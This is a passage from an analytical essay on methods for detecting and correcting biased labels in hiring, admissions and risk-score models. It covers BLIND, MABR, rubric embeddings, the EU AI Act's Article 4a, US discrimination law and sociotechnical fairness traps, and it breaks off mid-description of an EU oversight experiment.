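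To review a proposal without a list of sensitive attributes, Bob would need some way to find likely sources of bias in the data itself. He could, for example, measure how closely each attribute matches the refusals, rank the attributes by closeness, and alter the data to weaken the influence of those at the top. Such a ranking could help an institution that has no idea where to start. It might put career gaps near the top of a list of 40 features, and somebody could then look into them. Altering the data is riskier, because closeness does not show whether a feature was a fair reason for refusal. Take a delivery firm that has judged 400 applicants:

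| Applicants | Number | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Driving licence, no career gap | 100 | 36 |
| Driving licence, career gap | 100 | 84 |
| No licence, no career gap | 100 | 84 |
| No licence, career gap | 100 | 96 |

We can measure the distance between two yes-or-no attributes as the share of people for whom they differ. This simple measure is for illustration, and a real method may use a more elaborate one. "Refused" and "has a career gap" differ for 140 of the 400 people, so their distance is 0.35. The distance between "refused" and "has no licence" is also 0.35. An irrelevant attribute that half the applicants had would be about 0.5 from "refused".

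The calculation has found both features that influenced the firm, but it ranks them equally. If we swapped the names of the two columns, the file would be the same. Any method that uses only the numbers must therefore treat a driving licence and an unbroken career alike, however it measures distance. If it neutralises both, the firm will hire drivers without licences, so Bob has to know that the job involves driving in order to choose which feature to neutralise.

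Distances between pairs of attributes would also fail to reveal the prejudice of the panel that rejected minority men and majority women. In that file, "refused" is at a distance of 0.5 from both "woman" and "minority", as it would be from an irrelevant attribute. To find the prejudice, a method would have to measure combinations of attributes, and their number grows as quickly as the number of groups did in the table of 480.

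### Looking for examples that are too easy

Two methods for text look for a symptom of bias instead of a biased attribute. A model that relies on a crude shortcut, such as linking nurses with women, should succeed or fail in predictable ways. Orgad and Belinkov (2023), in *BLIND*, train a second, smaller model alongside the main one. This *success detector* receives the main model's internal representation of a text but not the correct answer, and predicts whether the main model will get it right. If it predicts this confidently and correctly, the example loses weight in the main model's training:

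weight = (1 − p)^γ

Here p is the probability the detector assigned to the actual outcome, and γ sets the strength of the correction. At γ = 0, every example has full weight.

This might help with the panel that penalised career gaps, which refused 20 of the 25 qualified women with a gap. If nothing in their applications separates the 20 from the other five, the main model refuses all 25, and the detector learns that these refusals will match the record 80 per cent of the time. With γ at 0.5, each of the 20 recorded refusals gets a weight of 0.45, and each of the five acceptances gets 0.89. The total weight of the refusals falls from four times that of the acceptances to twice, and at γ = 1 the two totals would be equal.

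BLIND can therefore weaken a prejudice that nobody has identified. But if the delivery firm had rightly refused 20 of 25 applicants without a driving licence, BLIND would weaken that pattern in exactly the same way. Orgad and Belinkov justify the method with a claim from earlier research that all simple correlations in complex language tasks are spurious. That may be reasonable for judging the mood of a sentence, but a job application contains many simple facts that should count.

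*MABR* (Yin, Wang and Ling, 2025) extends the idea by putting a detector on every layer of the main model, on the theory that early layers pick up biased words and later ones subtler stereotypes. The method flags every example for which a detector predicts success with high confidence, and every example the main model gets wrong. Further classifiers are then trained to distinguish flagged from unflagged examples using the main model's internal representations, while the main model is trained to produce representations that make this impossible.

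Both papers tested the same two tasks. One was to classify tweets as positive or negative, using a set of 100,000 labelled as African American or mainstream US English. The other was to predict people's occupations from about 400,000 online biographies. The gap in the table is the typical difference, in percentage points, between the true positive rates for the two dialects, or for men and women. All results are for BERT, a widely used language model.

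| Study and method | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: gap | Occupations: accuracy | Occupations: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orgad and Belinkov, no correction | 77.9% | 26.7 | 86.4% | 13.6 |
| Orgad and Belinkov, BLIND | 76.1% | 24.0 | 82.6% | 13.7 |
| Orgad and Belinkov, using group labels | 76.2% | 12.4 | 83.4% | 12.2 |
| Yin and colleagues, no correction | 77.1% | 24.3 | 86.9% | 13.5 |
| Yin and colleagues, BLIND | 75.9% | 20.2 | 82.6% | 13.6 |
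| Yin and colleagues, MABR | 76.6% | 13.7 | 85.7% | 10.1 |

BLIND reduced the dialect gap slightly. The version that used group labels, in which the second model predicts dialect or gender instead of success, cut it by more than half. On occupations, BLIND did not reduce the gap, though it improved other fairness scores. MABR did much better on both tasks. Its detectors on separate layers seem to matter, since without them its gap on occupations rose from 10.1 points to 12.8.

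Yin and colleagues' results for the uncorrected model and four of MABR's rivals match Orgad and Belinkov's to three decimal places on another fairness score for occupations. Separate training runs would be unlikely to agree so exactly, which suggests that some figures came from the earlier paper. If so, part of MABR's advantage could come from differences in how the two teams trained their models.

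It is also unclear how much BLIND's detector detects. Its accuracy was 76 per cent on tweets and 85 per cent on occupations. The main model was right on about 76 and 83 per cent of the test examples, so a detector that always predicted success would have scored nearly as well. On tweets, the detector identified 94 per cent of the main model's successes but only 22 per cent of its failures, so BLIND mostly reduces the weight of examples the model already gets right. Orgad and Belinkov think this is why it works, since the easy examples may contain the most bias.

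I have a larger doubt about using either method on human decisions. The labels in these tests were emojis from the tweets and occupations that people had stated in their biographies, so nobody's prejudice decided who counted as a nurse. The methods reduced a model's reliance on dialect and gender when the labels were roughly right, but neither paper tested them on labels from a biased panel.

In that case, their rules for choosing settings could exclude a fair model. Orgad and Belinkov took the strongest correction that kept at least 95 per cent of the best accuracy, and Yin and colleagues set the limit at 98 per cent. In the earlier example of a panel that wrongly refused 20 women, the fair model agreed with only 90 per cent of the recorded decisions, so it would fail both rules. An institution could relax the rules, but it would need some idea of how many of its labels were wrong.

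Ni, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness without Sensitive Attributes via Knowledge Sharing*, use a model's confidence to look for bias. They trained a model on the COMPAS re-offending data with race left out, then compared its error rates for two racial groups. The rates differed by at most 13 points in cases where the model's confidence was below 60 per cent, and by 35 to 37 points where it was above 80 per cent. Ni and colleagues attribute this to biased labels that the model has learned too well. Their remedy, *Reckoner*, trains one network starting from the high-confidence cases and another starting from the low-confidence ones, and shares knowledge between them. They report that it beat rival methods on accuracy and fairness.

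If they are right about the cause, preferential sampling corrects the wrong cases, since it changes only borderline ones. But a gap like this can appear even when every label is correct. Suppose a model is confident about 200 people in each of two groups, and 85 per cent of its predictions are right in both. It predicts re-offending for 180 people in one group and 20 in the other. It will miss 3 of the 156 people who re-offend in the first group, or 2 per cent, and 27 of the 44 in the second, or 61 per cent. The groups differ in how often their members re-offend, and confident predictions magnify the difference in error rates. So biased labels could explain the pattern in COMPAS, but the pattern doesn't prove that the labels are biased.

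### Who decides what counts as a reason

These methods can find features that influenced past decisions, but somebody still has to decide which of them should have. Ten years away from work may matter a good deal for a surgeon and hardly at all for a receptionist, though the records for both jobs could show the same pattern. An employer could check whether people with career gaps do worse once hired, but that evidence would come only from those the panel hired, who may have been unusually strong.

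Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023), in *Recommendations for Bias Mitigation Methods*, suggest using tools that explain a model's decisions, so that the people concerned can judge whether the reasons are fair. This does not require a fixed list of sensitive attributes, but it relies on people who may share the prejudice or, like Franglen at St George's, underestimate its effect.

Methods that work without group labels still need some labels for checking. Orgad and Belinkov warn that BLIND could create false confidence, especially without demographic data, because any remaining bias is then harder to discover. They advise developers to think about which harms their users might suffer and to collect a small validation set with demographic labels. Developers who follow this advice still have to choose which demographic attributes to label, though only for a sample of people.

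### What European law allows

Collecting that sample may be a legal problem. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of *special categories* of personal data, which include ethnic origin, political opinions and health, but not sex or age. Waller and colleagues note that organisations often avoid collecting sensitive attributes because of concerns or misconceptions about whether they may use them to audit a system.

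Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act originally made an exception that let providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, use sensitive data to correct bias. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2025) analysed that version in light of the clash between data protection and non-discrimination law. The Digital Omnibus on AI (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) then widened the exception. It has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

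The new text is Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems may "exceptionally process" special categories of data as far as this is "strictly necessary" for detecting and correcting bias, in the wording given by artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the conditions, all of which a provider must meet:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
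- Technical limits prevent re-use, and the provider applies up-to-date security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
- The provider controls and documents access, and no other party receives or sees the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.
- Its records explain why using the data was strictly necessary.

The article's second paragraph extends the permission to developers of other AI systems and to *deployers*, the organisations that use a system (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 4a AI Act*). They may rely on it for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. An employer that has bought a hiring model can therefore test it with data on ethnicity, if the employer meets the conditions. Under the old article, only the provider could rely on the exception. In January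 2026 the EU's data protection bodies recommended keeping the "strictly necessary" limit, the National Law Review reported, and the final text keeps it.

Article 4a permits this work, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and DLA Piper note that it creates no general duty to look for bias. The broader obligations for high-risk systems in areas such as employment do not start until December 2027.

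The conditions are easier to meet for a provider that already suspects a particular bias, because it can explain in its records why it needs data on ethnicity to test whether a model is rejecting minority applicants. A search through many attributes that nobody yet suspects would be harder to defend as strictly necessary. The deletion rule also works only if a provider can tell when it has corrected a bias. Amsterdam's correction seemed to have worked until the pilot. A provider that had deleted its data after the first test would have to collect more to detect such a change.

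### The American objection to group weights

A correction can be unlawful even when using sensitive data is permitted. Waller and colleagues write that, except in special cases, the UK's Equality Act prohibits changing an outcome because of a person's sensitive attribute, even to help a disadvantaged group. The same objection has been central to the debate in the United States.

*Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* (Xiang, 2021) describes a debate between two principles in American discrimination law. *Anti-classification* holds that treating people differently because of a protected attribute is discrimination, whatever the purpose. *Anti-subordination* holds that the law should break down hierarchies between groups, even if that requires considering group membership. Xiang found that the law strongly preferred decisions made without protected attributes. Most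 technical corrections need those attributes or proxies for them, so the law might allow a biased algorithm but prohibit the attempt to correct it.

A rule that the US housing department proposed in 2019 would have gone further by protecting housing algorithms from certain discrimination claims if they didn't use protected attributes or close proxies. In Kamiran and Calders's census test, deleting sex left the gap between men and women almost unchanged, so meeting that condition would do little to guarantee fairness. The department dropped the language on algorithms from its final rule in 2020. Xiang also describes a stalemate in which fear of liability discouraged companies from measuring bias at all.

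It is debatable whether reweighing violates the anti-classification principle. In the first section's example, an accepted woman's record counts for 1.33 and an accepted man's for 0.80, even if their applications are otherwise identical, so reweighing treats the two records unequally. Its defenders can reply that these are past applicants whose cases are closed, and that the finished model need not use a new applicant's sex. Opponents can answer that the weights are meant to change new applicants' chances according to their group. The objection is stronger against post-processing that sets a lower pass mark for one group, because sex or race then directly affects each new decision. BLIND and MABR largely avoid the objection because they use no group labels in training.

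Xiang proposes asking what caused a disparity. American statutes define discrimination as a decision made "because of" a protected attribute, so a developer might be allowed to use the attribute to cancel its effect on past decisions. The Commission for Racial Equality found the kind of evidence this would require at St George's, where a non-European name alone could worsen an applicant's score by 15 points. Reversing that change would undo a measured injury. Reweighing would give the same weights whether the disparity came from prejudice or from a real difference between the groups, so an institution that relied on the weights alone could not show a court that it was cancelling prejudice rather than favouring a group.

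## Master's admissions: choosing the features instead of re-weighting the records

The methods that search for unknown biases could not distinguish a fair reason for refusal, such as a missing driving licence, from an unfair one, such as a career gap. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) worked with admissions staff to decide which features of an application ought to count, then trained a model on those features alone. The method does not change the recorded labels or re-weight the records, and training needs no data on applicants' sex or race.

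They used 1,112 applications to a large master's programme in public policy. Each included a résumé, transcripts, essays and three letters of recommendation. Admissions officers had scored the applications from 4 to 20, with most between 10 and 17. Isley and colleagues treated these scores as the deserved labels and built an advantage for men into the training data:

recorded score = true score + Z for men, true score − Z for women

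Z is a random number with an average of b. The researchers raised b from 0 to 2.5. When b is 2.5, a man's recorded score is on average 5 points higher than an equally good woman's.

### How the inputs carry the bias

Developers often convert each document into a *text embedding*, a long list of numbers that summarises the text, so that similar texts get similar lists. People can't say what the individual numbers mean. Isley and colleagues used 250 of these numbers for each of the four kinds of document, added some structured data such as test scores, and trained a linear model to predict the recorded score. They left out gender and other demographic details.

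A model could still predict gender from the embeddings, with an AUC of 99.6 per cent. This means that, given a randomly chosen man and woman, it would rate the man as more likely to be male 99.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

This matters because a model trained to minimise its errors predicts roughly the average recorded score of people with the same inputs. If a share π of those people are men, the injected bias changes the prediction by

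b × (2π − 1)

The model's predictions are biased to the extent that its inputs reveal an applicant's gender. With b at 2, the additions and deductions cancel out if half the applicants with the same inputs are men and half are women. If 70 per cent are men, the prediction is 0.8 points too high, and if 99 per cent are men, it is 1.96 points too high.

To measure the effect, the researchers borrowed the method of audit studies. They had language models write a male and a female version of each application by changing names, pronouns, titles, family roles and memberships such as sororities. Isley and colleagues prove that, if the bias depends only on gender,

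gap between versions = gap with true labels + 2b × (π for male version − π for female version)

The researchers estimated the bracket at 0.91, so about nine-tenths of the injected advantage passed into the predictions. With another embedding model it was 0.67. With true labels, the gap was −0.64 ± 0.56 points, a slight preference for women. At a b of 2.5, the formula gives a male advantage of −0.64 + 5 × 0.91, or about 3.9 points, and the measured gaps broadly matched the formula. At this level of bias, when the researchers admitted the top fifth of applicants by predicted score, the share of women fell to almost zero. The average true score of the admitted class also fell, because weaker men had replaced stronger women.

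### Three ways to take gender out

**Redaction** hides signs of gender before the embedding is made. For example, Isley and colleagues removed names and replaced "he" and "she" with "they". A model could still predict gender from the redacted applications with an AUC of 81.3 per cent, using subtler patterns in the text.

Redaction passes the audit automatically, since the male and female versions become the same text. But real men and women still submit different applications, and an audit that changes only names and pronouns would miss the effect of those differences on scores. With b at 2, a redacted application still gains 0.8 points if 70 per cent of applications like it come from men, and loses 0.8 if 70 per cent come from women.

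Redaction can fail even when men and women have identical qualifications. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same anonymous job profiles under male and female names and had them write German résumés. They then removed the names and neutralised gendered job titles. Simple classifiers could still reliably identify which résumés had been written for a man, because the language models had used different words with the same meaning for men and women. Signals of ethnicity were much weaker.

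In Tan, Khoo and colleagues' *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), 18 language models inferred gender accurately from résumés without names, mainly from hobbies and activities. They also favoured some groups over others with the same qualifications. The researchers deliberately chose stereotypical details, such as building computers for men and baking for women, so ordinary résumés may reveal less.

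Redaction works when the name is the only clue to a candidate's gender. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, female names raised candidates' scores by 0.139 points, and hiding the names removed 0.135 points of that effect. Without the names, the male and female texts were identical, so no gender signal remained. A master's application includes essays and letters, which offer many more clues.

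**Orthogonalisation** removes gender from the numbers instead of the text, by adjusting the embedding until its features are uncorrelated with gender. If this worked perfectly, the admitted class would contain the same share of women as the applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for 50 places, and the best 50 applicants are 30 women and 20 men. The model would admit about 25 of each, so about five women would lose their places to weaker men. In the experiment, this method admitted a class with lower true scores than the rubric model described below, and still showed a moderate gap in the audit. The researchers add that the method might count as illegal gender balancing in the United States.

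**Marginalisation** scores each application twice, once in a male version and once in a female version, and averages the two predictions. It generally did better than redaction or orthogonalisation. One likely reason is that the model learns the bias mostly from obvious clues, such as names, and averaging cancels their effect. A model trained on redacted text has to learn the bias from subtle clues instead, and these still affect its predictions.

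But averaging also removes differences that made the predictions more accurate. The model trained on true scores had slightly favoured women, and Isley and colleagues suspect that it was using gender to make up for information the embeddings captured badly. For example, if women had better grades and the embeddings barely captured grades, a small bonus for women would improve the predictions. Averaging removes the bonus without restoring the information about grades. The marginalised model admitted a weaker class than the rubric model did, with substantially fewer women.

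### A rubric of 396 criteria

Isley and colleagues' own method begins with the guide that the programme's officers used for scoring. The researchers listed the information it called for, watched officers at work, and added features when a preliminary model's scores differed sharply from the officers'. The final rubric has 396 criteria:

| Source | Criteria | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 335 | Grades in particular courses, degree subject |
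| Letters | 39 | Strength of endorsement, technical skills mentioned |
| Essays | 14 | Clarity, grammar, whether the essay answers the question |
| Résumés | 8 | Time in different sectors, seniority, career trajectory |

A language model scores each application on the criteria. The researchers call the resulting list of scores a *rubric embedding*, and it predicts gender with an AUC of only 61.7 per cent. A simple statistical model then learns from the recorded labels how much each criterion should count.

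The panel that refused 20 qualified women over career gaps shows why choosing the features can work. Suppose the model receives only features that show who is qualified, with no trace of sex or career gaps. The panel accepted 80 of the 100 qualified applicants, so the model gives each of them an 80 per cent chance of acceptance and predicts that all will be accepted. The 20 wrong labels lower the predicted chance but don't change any of the model's decisions. This method doesn't require knowing how many labels were wrong, but somebody has to leave career gaps out of the inputs.

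The rubric model showed almost no audit gap at any level of bias. It also admitted the class with the best gender balance and the highest true scores. When the researchers instead added an advantage for white applicants, the rubric kept the racial mix of the class much steadier than the text embeddings did. A rubric could therefore give a school some protection against a prejudice it had not suspected.

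The audit result is less impressive than it sounds, because 335 of the 396 criteria could not differ between the male and female versions. Those criteria came from the transcripts, which the researchers left unchanged because the processed text contained no names or explicit signs of gender. The make-up and quality of the admitted class are better evidence.

Even on quality, the test favours the rubric, because the officers' scores served as the true labels and the researchers built the rubric from the officers' guide, then revised it to match their judgements. A model based on it should therefore be good at recovering those scores. The embeddings also captured past grades poorly, so some of the rubric's advantage may be unrelated to resisting bias.

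Two further checks reduce this worry. The first compared classes on applicants' earlier grades and test scores, and the rubric model's class was competitive, though not always the best. The second replaced the officers' scores with first-year grades in quantitative courses for students who enrolled in 2024, and injected the bias into those grades. The rubric model again chose better students than the embedding model did, and the share of women changed much less. However, the second check covered only students whom the officers had already admitted.

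### When extra information makes predictions worse

Developers usually give a model all the information they have, expecting it to ignore whatever is useless. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that this can fail when labels are biased. Its main example is a model that predicts arrests to estimate who will commit crimes.

Suppose two people were each arrested twice in the past year. The police catch half of all offences in one person's neighbourhood and a quarter in the other's. People in both places commit four offences a year on average, and anyone above or below that average tends to move halfway back to it the next year.

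| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests last year | 2 | 2 |
| Offences last year | 4 | 8 |
| Expected offences next year | 4 | 6 |
| Expected arrests next year | 2 | 1.5 |

A model that includes the neighbourhood correctly predicts more arrests for the first person, who will probably commit fewer crimes. A model without it rates the two equally, which is closer to the truth.

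Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give a general rule. If a feature is linked to the recorded label in one direction and to the true outcome in the other, among people who are alike on the remaining features, leaving it out improves predictions of the true outcome. The rule assumes that predictions rise or fall steadily with the feature. More generally, adding features changes the average squared error on the true outcome by

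improvement on the recorded label − 2C

where C is the average covariance between the larger model's predictions and the true outcome among people with the same basic features. If the extra features contain no further information about the true outcome, C is zero, and every gain in predicting the recorded label is an equal loss in predicting the true one. If the label errors are purely random, the usual advice holds and more information generally helps.

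Isley and colleagues tested this by giving a model both the rubric and the text embeddings. As the injected bias grew, this larger model predicted the biased scores better than a model given only the rubric, but predicted the true scores worse. A developer with only the recorded scores would therefore have chosen the larger model. Adding the embeddings to the rubric tests the idea more fairly than comparing the two, because the larger model did worse on the true scores despite having all the rubric's information about grades.

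The rule is harder to apply without the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used the records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in an American county to simulate who would offend again. A model that left out neighbourhood did better under some assumptions about neighbourhood and crime and worse under others. The arrest records could not show which assumptions were right.

### Predicting something else

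Sometimes a developer can replace the biased label. A hospital whose model predicts the cost of care, for example, could predict the need for care instead. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial cost-prediction system that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But at the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Hospitals and insurers spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of illnesses.

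The researchers trained new models on the same kind of data but with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted active chronic conditions. The researchers also worked with the manufacturer to try a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the bias by 84 per cent on one measure. However, Obermeyer told a US Senate committee that many of the biased algorithms were still in use (*AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, 2024).

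Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a synthetic version of the same data to test how much a developer could gain while still predicting cost. One model used all 150 available predictors, and a smaller one used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographics. The smaller model selected more patients with high medical needs and more Black patients, whatever the size of the programme.

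Changing the target works only if someone has already measured a better outcome. Hospitals record diagnoses for reasons unrelated to the algorithm, although patients with poor access to doctors may lack diagnoses too. Graduate schools have no obvious equivalent. First-year grades exist only for students who enrolled, so a school that trained on them would face the selective labels problem. Choosing better features is most useful where no better label exists.

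### Amazon's hiring tool

Amazon began building a program to rate job applicants in 2014, and by 2015 had found that it did not rate men and women alike for technical jobs. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) reports that the models had learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men. They penalised the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon made the models neutral to those terms but had no guarantee that they would not discriminate in other ways. It had disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations.

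The usual explanation for why Amazon's hiring model penalised the word "women's" is that the company's past hiring was biased. Isley and colleagues suggest that the data may instead have lacked job-relevant features that differed between men and women. Suppose an employer rightly hires everyone with experience of a certain system and no one else, but applicants' résumés don't mention that experience. If 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women have it, a model trained on the résumés learns that men have a 40 per cent chance of being hired and women 20 per cent. It then penalises the word "women's" because applicants who use it probably lack the experience, and this lowers the score even of a woman who has it.

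The admissions data offer some support for this. A model trained on the original scores slightly favoured women, and the preference almost disappeared when the researchers added better information about applicants. Dastin's account of Amazon is also consistent with a model that lacked useful information. The model gave little weight to common programming skills, favoured résumés with verbs such as "executed" that were more common on male engineers' résumés, and produced almost random results. But biased hiring decisions could have had the same effect on women's scores, and outsiders have no data to separate the two explanations.

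The right remedy depends on whether Amazon's labels were biased. If they were accurate, Amazon needed better features, and trying to correct the labels would have added errors. If they were biased, more detail about applicants could have made the model worse. A rubric partly addresses both problems because it adds relevant features that a text embedding may miss and leaves out irrelevant ones. Amazon's models recognised some 50,000 terms, so removing a few was unlikely to be enough in either case.

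### When the bias is in a criterion

A rubric gives much less protection when prejudice affects one of the features it lists. Isley and colleagues tested this by raising the recorded scores of applicants who had studied business, economics or engineering, most of whom were men, and lowering everyone else's. The rubric model still showed almost no audit gap, because changing an applicant's name does not change their degree subject. It also admitted more women than the model with text embeddings. But as the scoring advantage grew, the true quality of the class it admitted fell, eventually below that of the embedding model's class.

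The rubric lists degree subjects, so the model learned to overvalue those three subjects. The researchers had also exempted these features from the penalty that normally keeps a model's weights small, which made the test more severe. The model could learn a bias about career gaps in the same way, because career trajectory is one of the résumé criteria. A school could drop a criterion it distrusted, but dropping degree subject would also discard useful information about an applicant's preparation.

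The main experiment made bias easier for the method to remove because every man received the same advantage on average, whatever his application contained. The rubric could block that bias by hiding which applicants were men. Real selectors may instead undervalue kinds of experience that are more common among women, such as public service. If public service is on the rubric, a model trained on their decisions will undervalue it too.

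The original scores may also contain bias. After adjusting for the rubric, Isley and colleagues found no significant gap between men's and women's scores (0.17 points in men's favour, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.07 to 0.41). But this comparison assumes the criteria are fair. If the programme gave too much credit for something that men more often had, adjusting for it would hide the advantage.

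Admissions officers' scores can reflect their suspicions as well as applicants' merit. In Isley, Gaebler and Goel's *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), officers gave lower ratings to essays they believed AI had written. The penalty may be justified because the institution had banned such essays, but that doesn't mean it reflects applicants' ability.

Even a perfect record of past judgements would not settle what a school should reward. Isley and colleagues give the example of leadership experience, on which reasonable people disagree. Writing a rubric makes staff discuss such choices, but it takes a lot of their time. More precise criteria are also not necessarily fairer. *Using Large Language Models to Support High Volume Application Review* (2026) describes an undergraduate research programme that replaced vague criteria such as "contagious enthusiasm" with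 specific ones, including whether a student had applied for competitive opportunities. The coordinator found the new scores easier to verify, but a student whose school never mentioned such opportunities, or who had to work during the holidays, would be less likely to meet that criterion.

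## The proposal to treat fairness as a sociotechnical problem

Staff helped write the admissions rubric, and in a real admissions round they would also decide how closely to follow the model's scores. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that fairness has to cover human steps like these. They take the word *sociotechnical* from science and technology studies, a field that examines how people and machines work together as one system. They see fairness as a property of systems such as employment and criminal justice, and consider it a category error to call a model fair without considering the people around it.

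Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe (2021), in *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness*, reviewed 310 articles and found that some researchers treat unfairness as a fault in the software and others as a symptom of discrimination in society, but few study how software and society interact. For example, a government may ban the collection of data on ethnicity to prevent discrimination, but the ban also rules out fairness corrections that need such data.

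Both papers therefore judge the whole decision process. It includes the people whose past decisions supplied the labels, the model, the staff who act on its output, and the people who can contest the result. The effect of the staff is simple to write down:

final acceptance rate = (model's acceptance rate × share of its acceptances that staff keep) + (model's refusal rate × share of its refusals that staff reverse)

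Suppose a corrected model satisfies statistical parity, but staff treat its advice differently for men and women:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Model recommends | 50 | 50 |
| Of these, staff accept | 45 | 35 |
| Staff also accept, against the model's advice | 15 | 5 |
| Final acceptances | 60 | 40 |

The process has a 20-point gap even though the model has none. Conversely, a model that copied the panel from the first section would accept 50 men and 30 women, but the process would be fair if staff then found and accepted the 20 women who were wrongly refused.

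Testing the model alone cannot establish that a process is fair. Selbst and colleagues go further and say that ignoring the social setting makes technical fixes "ineffective, inaccurate, and sometimes dangerously misguided". Whether that is true depends on how often staff depart from a model's advice, and in whose favour.

### Five traps

Selbst and colleagues describe five traps for researchers who leave the social setting out.

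The *framing trap* is to model only part of the system that has to be fair. Most of the corrections in earlier sections account for possible bias in the labels and inputs, but not for what happens after the model's output. Suppose a firm uses one model to screen CVs and another to score video interviews, and hires everyone who passes both. Each model passes 50 of the 100 men and 50 of the 100 women who apply, so each satisfies statistical parity. But the same 50 men pass both, while only 25 women do, so the firm hires twice as many men as women. The teaching page *Science and Technology Studies* states the general rule that components that seem fair in isolation do not guarantee a fair system.

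The *portability trap* is to reuse a method where its assumptions no longer hold. Suppose a bus company finds that drivers over 50 are as safe as younger ones, and corrects its hiring model to accept equal shares of both age groups. A health service then uses the same software to choose patients for hearing tests. Hearing loss is much more common among older people, so equal shares would leave many of them without a test they need. Programmers are prone to this mistake because their training teaches them to value code that works anywhere. Selbst and colleagues compare the trap to the failure in West Africa of light bulbs and generators developed by French engineers. According to the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, the engineers had not considered how villages might share a generator or how people would pay for the electricity.

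The *formalism trap* is to assume that a formula can capture everything people mean by fairness. Suppose a housing association has 20 flats, and 100 applicants from each of two ethnic groups. One year it draws lots, and ten flats happen to go to each group. The next year the manager gives the flats to friends, ten in each group. The acceptance rates are identical, but in the second year the manager has cheated 180 people. Procedure also matters in American discrimination law. If one group's acceptance rate is less than 80 per cent of another's, the employer can still defend its test by showing that it is related to the job. The applicant can then reply that the employer refused to use an equally effective test that discriminated less. Selbst and colleagues add that people disagree about what fairness requires and change their minds, while software applies one fixed definition.

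The *ripple effect trap* is to overlook how a new tool changes the behaviour of the people around it. Suppose a university gives tutors a score for each student's risk of dropping out, based largely on attendance. Tutors start to spend their time on students with high scores, so a student who attends every lecture but doesn't understand the material gets less help than before. Other students learn to sign in and leave. The scores become a less reliable guide to who will drop out than they were when the university tested the model, even though the model has not changed.

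A risk score can also change what officials try to achieve. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) points out that many government decisions balance reducing risk against other goals. If a score makes officials give more weight to risk, better predictions may not lead to better decisions. Selbst and colleagues give the example of sentencing, where the law recognises at least seven purposes of punishment, including rehabilitation, and a prediction of re-offending serves mainly one of them.

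The *solutionism trap* is to assume that the answer must involve technology. Suppose 450 students apply for 400 places on a catch-up course in mathematics, and the university plans to spend £60,000 on a model that allocates the places fairly. If 50 more places would cost £40,000, the university could teach every applicant for less than the price of the model and would not need it.

### Risk scores in the hands of lay people

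The traps are arguments about what could go wrong. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports an early experiment on what people do with a risk score. Green and Chen recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed each 25 profiles of real American defendants. Participants estimated the chance that each defendant, if released before trial, would miss a court date or commit a crime. A randomly chosen group also saw a model's risk score. The model did not use race, but the profiles stated it because judges would know it too.

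For each defendant, Green and Chen measured how far the score moved people's estimates:

influence = (average estimate with the score − average estimate without it) / (score − average estimate without it)

If people guess 30 per cent by themselves and 40 per cent after seeing a score of 50, they have moved halfway to the score, so its influence is 0.5. When the score was higher than people's own guess, its influence was 25.9 per cent stronger for Black defendants than for white ones. If the influence was 0.5 for a white defendant, it would be 0.63 for a Black one, and the same score would raise the estimate to 42.6 per cent instead of 40. Participants were also 36.4 per cent more likely to set a Black defendant's risk above the model's score. Participants who saw the scores would have predicted more accurately if they had copied them.

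Green and Chen warn that judges may behave differently from lay people. They cite a study of Kentucky, which in 2011 required judges to use risk scores in all pretrial release decisions. The tool recommended immediate release without payment for 90 per cent of defendants. The share actually released this way rose only slightly, to 35 per cent, then fell back towards its old level, and the scores had no effect on racial disparities. This failure differs from the one in the experiment because the judges seem to have largely ignored the advice.

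### Professionals given fair and discriminatory advice

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight as a way to reduce risks to fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether oversight has that effect. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the three-step experiment.

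1. In February 2023, 528 people in Germany and Italy played the part of applicants. They added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, which stood in for doing a job. They also received 100 units of experimental money, which the researchers tripled, and decided how much to return to the lender.
2. The researchers trained models to predict who would do well at each task. The discriminatory version used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. The fair version left out gender and nationality.
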